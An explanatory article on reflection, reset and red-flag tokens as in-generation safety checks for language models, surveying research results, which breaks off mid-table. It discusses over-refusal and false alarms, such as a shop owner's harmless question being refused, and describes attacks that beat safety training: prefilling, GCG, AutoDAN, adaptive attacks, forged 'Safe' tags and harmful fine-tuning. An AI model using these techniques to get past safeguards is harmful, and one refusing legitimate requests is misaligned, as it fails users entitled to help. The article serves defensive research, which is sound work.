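# Self-reflection tokens as a safety intervention during text generation: when they fire, what they say and what false alarms cost

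## How a model can interrupt its own output

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, but this training has its strongest effect at the very start of a reply, and a model that has begun to give harmful help tends to continue. One proposed remedy is the reflection marker, a special token or short phrase in the model's output that opens a safety check on the text so far. After the check, the model continues, rewrites a passage, starts again or stops. Some researchers train models to produce the marker themselves, while others leave the model unchanged and have a surrounding program insert it during generation. Sceptics suspect that much of the benefit comes from models refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

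Using special tokens to interrupt a model's output began as a way to make answers more accurate. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added "reflection tokens" to a model's vocabulary, which the model used to call for a document search and then to grade its own answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to safety with a reset token that discards an unsafe beginning.

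### Tokens, decoding and the thinking trace

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in that vocabulary. A program then picks one entry, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is decoding. In the notation of Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, slightly simplified, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product:

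p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens include the user's request and everything the model has written so far, so an early word can influence the rest of a long answer. The formula has no term for where a token came from, so a phrase that a program inserts into the output becomes part of the context for the next token, just as the model's own words do. This is why reflection can work without any training.

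The vocabulary also holds special tokens, which serve as control signals and do not occur in ordinary text. OpenAI (2025) published the list for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 marks the start of its content, and 200002 marks the end of the reply, where the surrounding software should stop decoding. The model predicts these tokens in the same way as ordinary ones, such as token 17, the digit 2, and only the software treats them differently. A developer who wants a model to flag harm in its own text can therefore add another special token, train the model on examples that contain it, and write software that reacts when it appears.

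The gpt-oss format also separates the thinking trace, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, from the answer. When asked for the sum of 2 and 2, the model first writes in an "analysis" channel that this is simple arithmetic, then gives the answer in a "final" channel. A safety check can run in the trace, out of the user's sight. But the trace can itself be unsafe. OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users because it did not train the trace to the safety standard of the final answer. In one case from *Self-ReSET* (2026), a model starts planning a fabricated news article, including invented quotes, from the first token of its trace.

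### Why refusals depend on the first few words

Safety alignment here means training a model to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful on others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that this training mostly changes a model's first few output tokens, and they called this shallow safety alignment. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model before safety training produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but for only 2.1% when they forced its replies to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that opens with such an apology usually goes on to decline, and the model had learned that pattern before safety training.

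Attackers use prefilling, which means starting a reply with words the model did not choose, to elicit harmful answers rather than stop them. Qi and colleagues prefilled the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let safety-trained models continue. As the prefilled passage grew longer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%. The researchers also compared the predictions of versions with and without safety training, token by token, along a set of harmful answers. They used KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The two versions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

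Part of the explanation is that people who write example refusals for the training data do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it scores only what the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation for why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. After the first words of a refusal, even a model without safety training predicts the rest fairly well, so the later tokens provide little learning signal. The paper's proof assumes that this model gives later tokens a probability close to 1, but the measured averages on two Llama models were around 0.5. At that level, the proof's bound on the size of the later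 changes is too loose to rule anything out. The proof is better read as a description of a tendency, and Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison is firmer evidence. The measurements do help explain why a reply that has begun to comply continues to do so, because the probability of the next token rose after the opening for harmful answers as well as for refusals.

These Llama and Gemma models are old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% on several open-weight models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate also fell below 25% after 100 tokens. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same diagnosis and describes an attack that needs no prefilling, in which a user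 leads the conversation over several innocent-looking turns to a point where the model would naturally begin its reply by complying.

Results for the strongest commercial models are more mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted to look, detected 9–35% of prefilled passages that ran against its preferences, with no false positives. Models also often returned to their usual behaviour without reporting that the passage was not their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than its predecessor. Ordinary customers can no longer prefill recent Claude models. The vendor Agno's release note, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), lists version 4.6 and later as not supporting prefilled replies. Prefilling is still possible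 with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls the decoding.

Ordinary training can address the problem without any marker if it reaches deeper into the reply. Qi and colleagues did this with training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma model trained in this way. After 500 prefilled harmful tokens, it refused 47–61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. This is a large gain, but the model still answered roughly half of the requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes further progress. Its training method lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe response by 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for the baseline.

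Reflection markers let a model respond to safety problems in text it has already written. Zhang and colleagues hypothesised in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that checking safety after some text exists can be easier than preventing every unsafe opening in advance. A marker also makes the change of course explicit, so software can detect it and act on it.

### The four design choices

Every design has to settle what makes the marker appear, what form the marker takes, what the check consists of and what happens next.

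The model may trigger an interruption itself by generating the marker, which decoding selects like any other token. Developers can adjust how readily this happens. *Self-RAG*, for example, lets them start a document search whenever the probability of the relevant token passes a chosen threshold. Interruptions may also follow a fixed schedule, such as a check every 32 tokens. Or an outside signal may trigger them, such as a low safety score from a guard model (a separate classifier that judges whether text is harmful).

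The marker may be a single special token or an ordinary phrase such as "let me check what I have written". *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) uses two special tokens in a row, one for the category of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete. *Any-Depth Alignment* reuses the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, so it needs no new ones.

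The text after the marker varies even more. A reset token needs no further reflection because the token itself is the verdict. Phan and colleagues reduce the check to one word by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word. Ma and colleagues have the model write an assessment of the user's intent and then an explicit decision before each reply begins, where the shallow effect of safety training is strongest.

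The last choice is what to do after the check. If the check finds nothing wrong, the model continues. If it finds harm, the system can rewrite a passage, start the reply again or stop. *SafeSpec* (2026) compares two of these responses: a hard stop with a fixed refusal, and a return to an earlier point where a reflection prompt steers the model towards a safe answer. Sel and colleagues favour rewriting a passage, arguing that a user should not lose pages of correct code because of one offensive comment.

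Backtracking is the general term for discarding text and generating again from an earlier point, and it can work in two ways. Phan and colleagues return the model to the last checkpoint that passed, so the harmful passage no longer influences what comes next. With the reset token, and in the design of Sel and colleagues, the harmful passage stays in the model's context and the software removes it only from what the user receives. Leaving it there may help the model write a safer second attempt. It also requires a service that shows text as it arrives to hold back a small buffer, so that the user doesn't see the passage before it is removed.

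### One trace, worked twice

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant how to take clothes from a shop without paying, and has prefilled the reply with "Sure, here is how." The model continues, "Start by picking a time when the staff are". In this example, checks run on a fixed schedule and one is now due, so the surrounding program inserts the marker, "Let me check the text so far." The model writes the reflection, "This is the beginning of advice on theft. Harmful." The chosen action is to start again, so the program discards the entire reply so far. The model then writes a new one, declining to help with shoplifting and offering to look for low-cost clothing nearby.

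In this case, a hard stop would also have prevented the theft advice, but it would not have included the offer of help. Rewriting a passage would have gained little, because the reply contained nothing worth keeping.

Now the owner of a clothes shop asks the same assistant which parts of a sales floor are hardest to supervise. The reply begins: "Thieves tend to prefer corners that staff cannot see from the till, so". The schedule triggers a check at the same point, with the same marker. If the reflection reads "This is advice on preventing theft. Harmless," the model continues, and the interruption has added a few tokens of computation. But the model could just as easily focus on "thieves" and "cannot see" and judge the reply harmful. The software would then discard a good opening, and the owner might receive a refusal.

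A reply to a thief and a reply to a shopkeeper could share whole sentences, since both can use information about a shop's blind corner. Whether the text is harmful depends partly on the request and its likely purpose, which a check of the reply alone would miss.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

For any stretch of text there are four possible outcomes.

| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
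| **Harmful text** | Catch: the system has a chance to correct the reply | Miss: the harmful text continues |
| **Harmless text** | False alarm: delay, and possibly a lost answer | Normal reply without interruption |

When the marker fires on a fixed schedule, it appears in every reply that is long enough, so for those designs the columns are better read as "harmful verdict" and "no harmful verdict". A false alarm is a marker or a harmful verdict on harmless text. The shop owner's first outcome was the minor kind, a marker alone, and the second was the more serious kind, a harmful verdict.

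Most published results use two other measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model ends up fulfilling, usually under some form of attack such as prefilling. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Both measure the outcome of a whole request, whereas the table describes a moment within the text, so an error at one moment may not change either rate. A system that misses harm at the first check but catches it at the second can still record no successful attack. A false alarm raises the over-refusal rate only if the reply ends in a refusal. If the model resets unnecessarily and then answers properly, the user loses some time. In the tests of the reset token on safety prompts, resets, whether necessary or not, delayed the first usable token by about a second on average.

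A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to commit to a decision before each reply, its average share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. But over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%. Similarly, in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the model before it, but also refused more legitimate ones.

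## The case for training the model to mark risk: learning from annotated text

A model that has learned to produce a reflection marker can check its own reply with almost no extra computation. At every step it already computes the marker's probability from the user's request and the reply so far, so the check needs no second model or separate pass over the text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang and colleagues compare their reset token to a classifier that judges the reply again each time the model adds a token. Because the marker can appear after any token, an attacker who wants a long harmful answer has to suppress it at every step.

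A further argument is that a model understands its own output better as its abilities grow. Attackers have got past GPT-4's safety training by writing requests in Zulu or in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A small outside classifier may be unable to read such a request, but a model that can answer it must be able to read it. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds, in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, that safeguards inside a model should improve as the model does. This is plausible, but neither group tested encoded or translated requests.

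Developers can teach the model to write the marker by training it on annotated text, examples that already contain the marker in the right places. (The main alternative, training with rewards, scores the model's own attempts.) But examples of catching harm have to contain harm, and a model normally learns to write whatever it trains on. The choice of which tokens carry the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, therefore matters a great deal. The usual loss for a single token is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token that carries no loss still serves as context for later ones, but the model is not trained to write it.

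### Learning to start again

Zhang and colleagues began with ordinary safety data, in which each request x comes with a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻. Developers usually discard the unsafe replies when they train a model to imitate good ones. Here those replies supplied the mistakes from which the model learned to recover. The researchers cut each unsafe reply off at random points until Llama Guard 2, a guard model, judged the remaining opening to be unsafe. The opening then held enough text for the model to recognise the harm, but the harmful passage did not run on for long. After it they placed the reset token and the safe reply. Averaged over the examples, the loss is:

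L = − log p(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely after an unsafe opening, and the second is normal training on safe replies. The unsafe opening is masked, meaning that it appears only to the right of the bar, as context, and the loss doesn't train the model to write it.

Imitation alone rarely taught the models to reset. Across 1,033 harmful test prompts, Llama-3-8B produced the reset token 0.2% of the time and Gemma-2-2B 2.4%. The researchers then added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better reply began unsafely, then reset and became safe, while the worse one stayed unsafe. In others, the better reply stayed safe, while the worse one broke off, reset and became unsafe. Both replies in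 a pair begin with the same text. DPO depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities, so the shared opening cancels out and the model learns only from the text that starts where one reply resets and the other does not.

After this stage the models reset on 49.9% (Llama) and 60.6% (Gemma) of the harmful prompts. Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of these prompts and Gemma to 6.1%, compared with 5.2% and 10.8% for versions that went through both stages on the same data without the reset token. Safety examples made up a tenth of the training data, with 1,367 pairs against 12,260 general ones. In early experiments, an even split hardly improved safety and made the models much less helpful. With the final mix, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

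Llama reset on about half of the prompts, although the version without the reset token had replied unsafely to only one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were false alarms. In one of their examples, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again in more formal words. The preference pairs used in training may have contributed to this, because they mark a needless reset as a mistake only when an unsafe reply follows it. The model never saw a reset from one safe reply to another marked as wrong. The researchers considered adding such pairs but left them out for simplicity.

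In another example, the model resets after the single word "Sure". The text contains nothing harmful at that point, so the model must be reacting to the request and to having started to comply. Seeing the request lets the model react before it writes anything harmful, but it also means that a marker can work as a slightly delayed refusal. On harmless requests the models almost never reset. A provider can make resets rarer by subtracting a fixed amount from the reset token's score before the model's scores are converted to probabilities. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay on harmful prompts and kept safety at a similar level, while subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

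The benefit was larger when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. Sampling raised the ordinary Llama model's rate of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 14.4%, but raised the rate for the model with the reset token only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Over ten tries at each harmful prompt, the ordinary model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of prompts, and the model with the reset token did so for 16%. Zhang and colleagues consider even 16% far too high for users to accept.

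They also tested four attacks. Besides prefilling, they used GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the request, and AutoDAN, which evolves long, readable prompts from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. The adaptive attack is a version of GCG that they designed against the reset token. These are the results for Llama:

| Attack | Attack success rate without the reset token | Attack success rate with it | Replies containing a reset |
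|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

The adaptive attack searches for a string that makes harmful text likely while keeping the probability of a reset below about 0.7% at every position. If the model resets anyway, the attack adds the text before the reset to its target and searches again, for up to an hour per request on a high-end GPU. Even so, it succeeded only slightly more often than standard GCG against Llama, and slightly less often against Gemma (27.5% compared with 32.0%). Suppressing a marker at every position was difficult, which supports the argument for learned markers. The test assumes that the attacker cannot type the reset token or change its probability, and a provider can enforce this only on its own servers.

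AutoDAN does not account for the reset token, but it was still the most successful attack. The model reset in 84.5% of replies, yet 37.0% of replies were harmful. These shares total 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of replies were harmful despite a reset. A reset discards the reply but keeps the request, so the attack text can also influence the second attempt. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider could send a fixed refusal after any reset. This would have capped AutoDAN's success rate at 15.5%, but every false alarm would then leave the user without an answer.

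A full restart discards a long reply even when only one sentence is toxic, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to return to any earlier point and replace only what went wrong. Developers can turn this off or adjust how often it happens for each safety policy. The method also needed different training examples, because most of these replies called for an edit rather than a refusal. Sel and colleagues had one model ask and answer questions on various topics, and another annotate the places where the answers violated a particular policy.

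### A flag that leaves the reply alone

A model with the reset token has to recognise harm and also write a safe replacement. Xhonneux and colleagues train their model only to recognise harm. It adds a red flag token to a harmful reply and otherwise carries on as before, and the provider's software decides whether the user receives the reply. Ordinary safety training has to make likely answers unlikely, which can make the model worse at harmless tasks. The researchers want to avoid this by training the model to add one token, which is a much smaller change.

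They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and sampled 32 harmful replies to each after disabling the model's tendency to refuse. Another 5,000 examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In each harmful reply they chose a random position i for the flag. Let x̂ and ŷ be a harmful request and reply, x and y a harmless request and reply, p the model in training, and p₀ a fixed copy of the original model. The loss has three parts:

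L_flag = − Σ log p(flag | x̂, ŷ before j), summed over positions j from k to i

D_after = KL( p(ŷ from i | x̂, ŷ before i, flag) ‖ p₀(ŷ from i | x̂, ŷ before i) )

D_benign = KL( p(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x) )

L = 3 L_flag + D_after + 8 D_benign

L_flag is the cross-entropy on the flag. It raises the flag's probability at every position from a minimum offset k up to i, so the model learns that the flag may come at any of them. D_after uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep the text after the flag close to what the original model would have written without the flag. D_benign does the same for entire harmless conversations.

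None of the three terms makes the words of a harmful reply more likely. D_benign, which has the largest weight in the loss (8), also discourages false alarms. The flag is a reserved vocabulary entry that the original model never used, so p₀ gives it almost no probability, and KL divergence in this direction becomes large when p gives such a token more. The loss therefore keeps the model's predictions nearly the same in harmless conversations and after a flag, but in harmful text before the flag, some probability must move to the flag.

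A small shift in the flag's probability is enough, because the provider does not have to wait for the model to write the flag. In the tests, software read that probability at each step and raised the alarm when it passed 0.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, or 1% for a Mistral model, so the flag rarely needed to appear in the text.

Training the model to flag from the first token of a reply pushed it towards judging the request alone, and the flag's probability then also rose when the reply was a refusal. For Llama and Mistral, the researchers therefore started at the 16th token. In half of the cases, they also hid the request and the earlier part of the reply when computing D_after, which left the flag as the only context. They aimed to make the model store information about the harmful text in the flag and use it when predicting what followed.

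Xhonneux and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag's probability passed the threshold. On 159 harmful requests, the flagged models stopped nearly all prefilling attacks and nearly all attempts to get a harmful answer by asking up to 16 times. They also performed similarly to the original models on tests of general knowledge and on 159 harmless prompts, 40 of them phrased like HarmBench requests. Attacks that used access to the model's internals worked better. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal defeated the flag on Mistral and Phi-3.5, though not on Llama. But an attacker with that access can use the harmful text whether or not it is flagged, so the researchers treat these attacks as a check on the method's limits.

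The prefilling result is easier to achieve than the reset token's, because the software could also read the flag's probability on the attacker's own words. The model had to recognise harmful text but did not have to change what it wrote next. A simpler design, in which the flag could appear only as the first token of the reply, did about as well against prefilling and repeated sampling, so those tests provide little evidence that letting the flag appear at any position helps.

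Better evidence comes from longer conversations. The researchers placed harmful requests after harmless chats, producing texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. The training examples had contained only one request and one reply, but the flag's probability did not fall with length. In one example plotted token by token, it stayed low during the assistant's harmless turns and rose sharply when harmful content appeared.

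### Labels inside the thinking trace

Reasoning models offer another place for annotations, since a thinking trace falls naturally into steps. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, put a label after each step that marks it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. They collected traces from a large DeepSeek-R1 model, using Alpaca instructions for ordinary use and harmful requests for the rest. That model's own labels were mostly "rethink", so a guard model then labelled the steps more precisely. The training loss covers the trace, the labels and the final answer, and a further term applies to the labels alone:

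L_label = − log σ( log p(correct label) − log p(opposite label) )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term shrinks as the correct label becomes more likely relative to its opposite, so minimizing it gives the model extra training in choosing between the two.

The labels made a large difference for some models. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 92% of requests against the original Vicuna-7B, 82% after training on traces without labels, and 37% after the full training. For Llama-3-8B, the traces alone accounted for most of the improvement. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, fell from 52% before training to 1% after the full training and 0% after training without the labels. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-14B gave full answers slightly more often after training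 than before.

Zhu and colleagues also cut QwQ-32B's reasoning short, so that the model replied in about 29 words. The PAIR attack then succeeded on 8% of requests, up from 2% with full reasoning but well below the 46% before training. Most of the protection remained even though the model had almost no room to write and label its steps. Training on annotated text can make a model safer even when the annotations play little part in the reply, so a low attack success rate alone does not show that the marker flagged any risk.

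In *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of recovering from harmful output to reasoning models. Their special Self-Reflection token lets a model reflect and recover during generation, and it fits into standard post-training. It reduced HCR, their safety measure (lower is better), from 13.8% to 4.1%, and the models also became more helpful. Safety also improved under several attacks, including one designed specifically against the mechanism, although the researchers had not trained the models on attacks. The relative reduction in HCR, about 70%, is close to what the reset token achieved for Llama, but the two results come from different measures and models.

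### Annotating the pretraining text

All of these methods add the marker after the model has learned to write. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents Safety Reflection Pretraining, which adds it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text.

A program splits each document into segments of whole sentences, each up to about 100 words long. A small guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, then classifies each segment as "Safe", or as "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". The program inserts this verdict after the segment, between the tags that normally enclose a thinking trace. After an "Unsafe" verdict, the program also adds the end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop writing there and no extra software is needed to detect the verdict.

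The model learns the verdicts through ordinary next-token prediction. When the researchers later train it to follow instructions, they divide the example replies in the same way and begin each reply with a verdict on the user's request. The loss covers the whole reply, including the verdicts, but not the request.

In this design, the model has learned from its training text to write a marker after every segment, and only the verdict indicates whether something is wrong. Up to a segment of harmful text can therefore appear before the model stops. In one of the published examples, a reply about breaking into a car gives one numbered step before the verdict ends it.

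Li and colleagues chose pretraining because they doubt that cleaning the data is enough. To test this, they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and health outcomes. In this world, asking what a drug does is harmless, even if the effect is bad, because patients need to know about side effects, but asking which drug causes a bad outcome is harmful. They trained small models of 135 million parameters on text about this world and then attacked them with prefilling.

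A model trained without any statements that led from a bad outcome back to its cause still answered 30.60% of the harmful questions. It had learned from permitted text that a drug causes, say, heart failure, and from harmless cases how to reason from an outcome to its cause, and it could combine the two. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings worked less well, and the model answered 43.00% of the harmful questions. Removing every mention of a bad outcome nearly eliminated successful attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. With the regular verdicts, attacks succeeded on 7.60% of questions and accuracy was 75.00%.

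This is good evidence that dangerous answers can arise from safe data, but weaker evidence for how well verdicts work in practice, since every label in an artificial world is correct by construction. The experiment also showed that prefilling the reply with a forged "Safe" tag was a more effective attack than prefilling it with the word "The", which succeeded on 3.60% of questions. In a harder version that required the model to connect two steps of cause and effect, the forged tag succeeded on 16.80% and "The" on 0.40%. A provider therefore has to stop users from writing the tag themselves.

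For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without verdicts. Plain harmful requests almost never succeeded against any of the models, so the attacks are more informative. The figures show the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, as judged by another language model. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests.

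| Training stages with verdicts | Prefilling | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.24 | 21.19 | 35.70 |
| Pretraining only | 65.45 | 22.37 | 60.15 |
| Post-training only | 17.68 | 4.89 | 7.41 |
| Both | 7.47 | 2.89 | 1.56 |

Adding verdicts only in pretraining did not help, because later training on ordinary replies did not preserve the habit of writing them. Most of the improvement came from adding them in post-training, which takes much less compute. Adding them in pretraining as well cut the remaining successful attacks by roughly 40% to 80%, depending on the test. However, the prefilled passages were only 20 characters long, so these results do not show how the models would respond after hundreds of harmful tokens, where a check that runs throughout the reply should have its greatest advantage.

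Including verdicts in pretraining also helped the model catch more unsafe responses. It recognised 91.22% of them (recall), compared with 80.35% when verdicts were introduced only in post-training. Precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that were correct, fell from 97.75% to 94.89%. This is probably a good trade for a safety check, although a larger share of "unsafe" verdicts would be wrong in everyday use, where unsafe text is rarer than in the test data.

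The guard model that supplied the labels detected 91.3% of unsafe responses on the same benchmarks, almost exactly the recall of the model that learned from it, as expected if that model mainly learned to reproduce the guard's labels. The guard's errors therefore matter. The guard wrongly flagged only 3.6% of harmless responses but 37.4% of harmless prompts, and every reply in the post-training data begins with its label for the prompt.

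The model with verdicts did not refuse more ordinary requests. On 300 Alpaca instructions, it was helpful 96.00% of the time, compared with 93.67% for the model without them. SafeLM, a model of the same size whose developers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data, scored 88.66% and refused requests such as one for a diaper advertisement. But Alpaca contains mostly everyday tasks. The researchers did not measure refusals on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as the shop owner's question about blind spots, where a guard's mistakes about prompts would do the most damage.

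The researchers tested how often the verdict should appear, using smaller models with 360 million parameters. With segments of up to 100 words, prefilling led to harmful compliance on 21.21% of requests. This rose to 26.96% at 200 words and 39.39% at 300, then fell to 33.03% at 1,000. On AdvBench, GCG succeeded 0.67% of the time at 100 words and at least 22% of the time at every longer setting. The shortest interval was clearly the best, but the irregular results at longer intervals suggest that something besides the interval also affected them. The researchers did not try segments shorter than 100 words.

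It is uncertain how much pretraining verdicts would add to a much larger model. Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and those trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training were the most robust at every size. But the gap narrowed at larger sizes, because models trained on verdicts only in post-training quickly improved at classification as size increased. The group's pipeline needs about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens, and leading developers train on far more text. The researchers suggest that annotating only the last part of the pretraining text might keep most of the benefit.

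### When someone else retrains the model

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can weaken safety training even when the examples are harmless. The model can also lose its habit of marking risk, since it learned that habit through training too.

Xhonneux and colleagues respond by storing everything the model learned about the red flag in a separate LoRA module, a small set of weight changes that a provider can add to a model or remove from it. After a customer has fine-tuned the original model, the provider adds the module. The researchers tried this on a Llama model after an attack with about 100 harmful examples. The flag still separated harmful from harmless requests well, although catching more harm meant accepting more false alarms. A flag that could appear only at the start of the reply did much worse in this test,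 which is the clearest evidence in the paper for training the flag at varying positions.

The module did not undo legitimate fine-tuning. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the model's score from 24.1% to 61.0%. The score was 62.2% with the module added once and 59.4% with it added twice.

Li and colleagues rely on two measures that the provider controls. The provider mixes about 30 of its own annotated examples into the customer's data, and it starts every reply with the opening tag of a verdict so that the model has to begin with a judgement. With both measures in place, harmful compliance was 0.00% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7.00% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, while models without verdicts exceeded 75% in the harmful case. The habit of giving verdicts lasted longer when the model had learned it in pretraining than when it had learned it only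 in post-training, in which case it soon disappeared under harmful fine-tuning.

Without the two measures, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.50%. Much of the protection against hostile fine-tuning therefore came from the provider reinforcing the habit and triggering each check itself. A richer annotation, which follows each verdict with a short hint about what comes next, reduced harmful compliance under prefilling to 0.30%. But after fine-tuning on mathematics without the provider's measures, the rate rose to 33.50%, higher than with plain verdicts. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it this way, so neither form of annotation offers much protection against a determined user of an open-weight model.

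## The case for training the model to mark risk: learning from rewards

Annotated text shows a model where someone else placed the marker. Researchers who favour rewards argue that this does not teach the model the harder skill of knowing when to reflect on its own errors. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore practises on its own mistakes, and the score can depend on whether an interruption was justified.

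Much of the evidence for this argument comes from tests on math problems. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems and then told it that its solution might contain an error. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems, but on 15.8% it reconsidered a right answer and changed it to a wrong one.

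At first, fine-tuning on successful corrections raised the share of spoiled answers to 19.6%. Adding examples in which a correct answer stayed correct cut it to 2.2%, but the model then repaired only half as many wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. Models learned to make few or no changes, and those that learned to correct the stored mistakes in the training data became worse at correcting their own.

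Their alternative was reinforcement learning with a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two attempts, each 0 or 1, the bonus is α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive constant. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it spoils a right one, and zero when a right answer stays right. With the bonus, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, and the model spoiled only 1.4% of answers. Without it, the gain was 2.6 points instead of 4.4. The model always made a second attempt in these tests, so they provide little evidence about when to interrupt, but they show that a reward can discourage needless changes.

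### REFLECTOR: examples from a teacher

*REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *ShallowDefend*, uses rewards to train a model to produce safety markers. It focuses on indirect jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task. In one such attack, DRA, the user supplies a list of odd phrases with some letters in brackets, then asks the model to join those letters into a question and answer it. Harmful text tends to appear only after the first 20 tokens, when a safeguard that acts on the opening words has already let the reply through.

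The first stage of training still uses copied examples, because an untrained model hardly ever produces the kind of reflection that a reward could reinforce. The researchers build each example in four steps:

1. The model answers a DRA request, and the researchers divide its reply into steps.
2. They cut the reply after a randomly chosen step and discard the rest.
3. A teacher model, GPT-5, reads what remains and writes two segments. The "reflect" segment explains what was wrong, and the "explore" segment proposes a safe direction. A special token opens each one.
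4. A continuation follows the teacher's guidance and ends safely, usually with a refusal and a lawful alternative.

The random cut teaches the model that it can reflect at any point in a response. But the cut can fall before anything harmful has appeared, whereas for the reset token a guard model first had to judge the opening unsafe. The teacher's instructions still call the text an "incorrect partial solution" every time. A rule-based filter is supposed to keep only examples that move from a harmful opening to a safe ending, but simple rules are a weak test of whether an opening is harmful. These examples probably teach the model how to write a reflection better than when to write one, so the second stage has to teach the timing.

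### What REFLECTOR's reward encourages

In the second stage the model writes eight replies to each request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward for a reply is:

r = r_safety + r_reflect

The safety part is 1 if the final output is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The reflection part is +λ if the model reflects and the output is harmless, −λ if it reflects and the output is still harmful, and 0 if it does not reflect. With λ = 0.3, the value that worked best, four possible replies to a request for burglary advice score as follows:

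| Reply | Safety | Reflection | Total |
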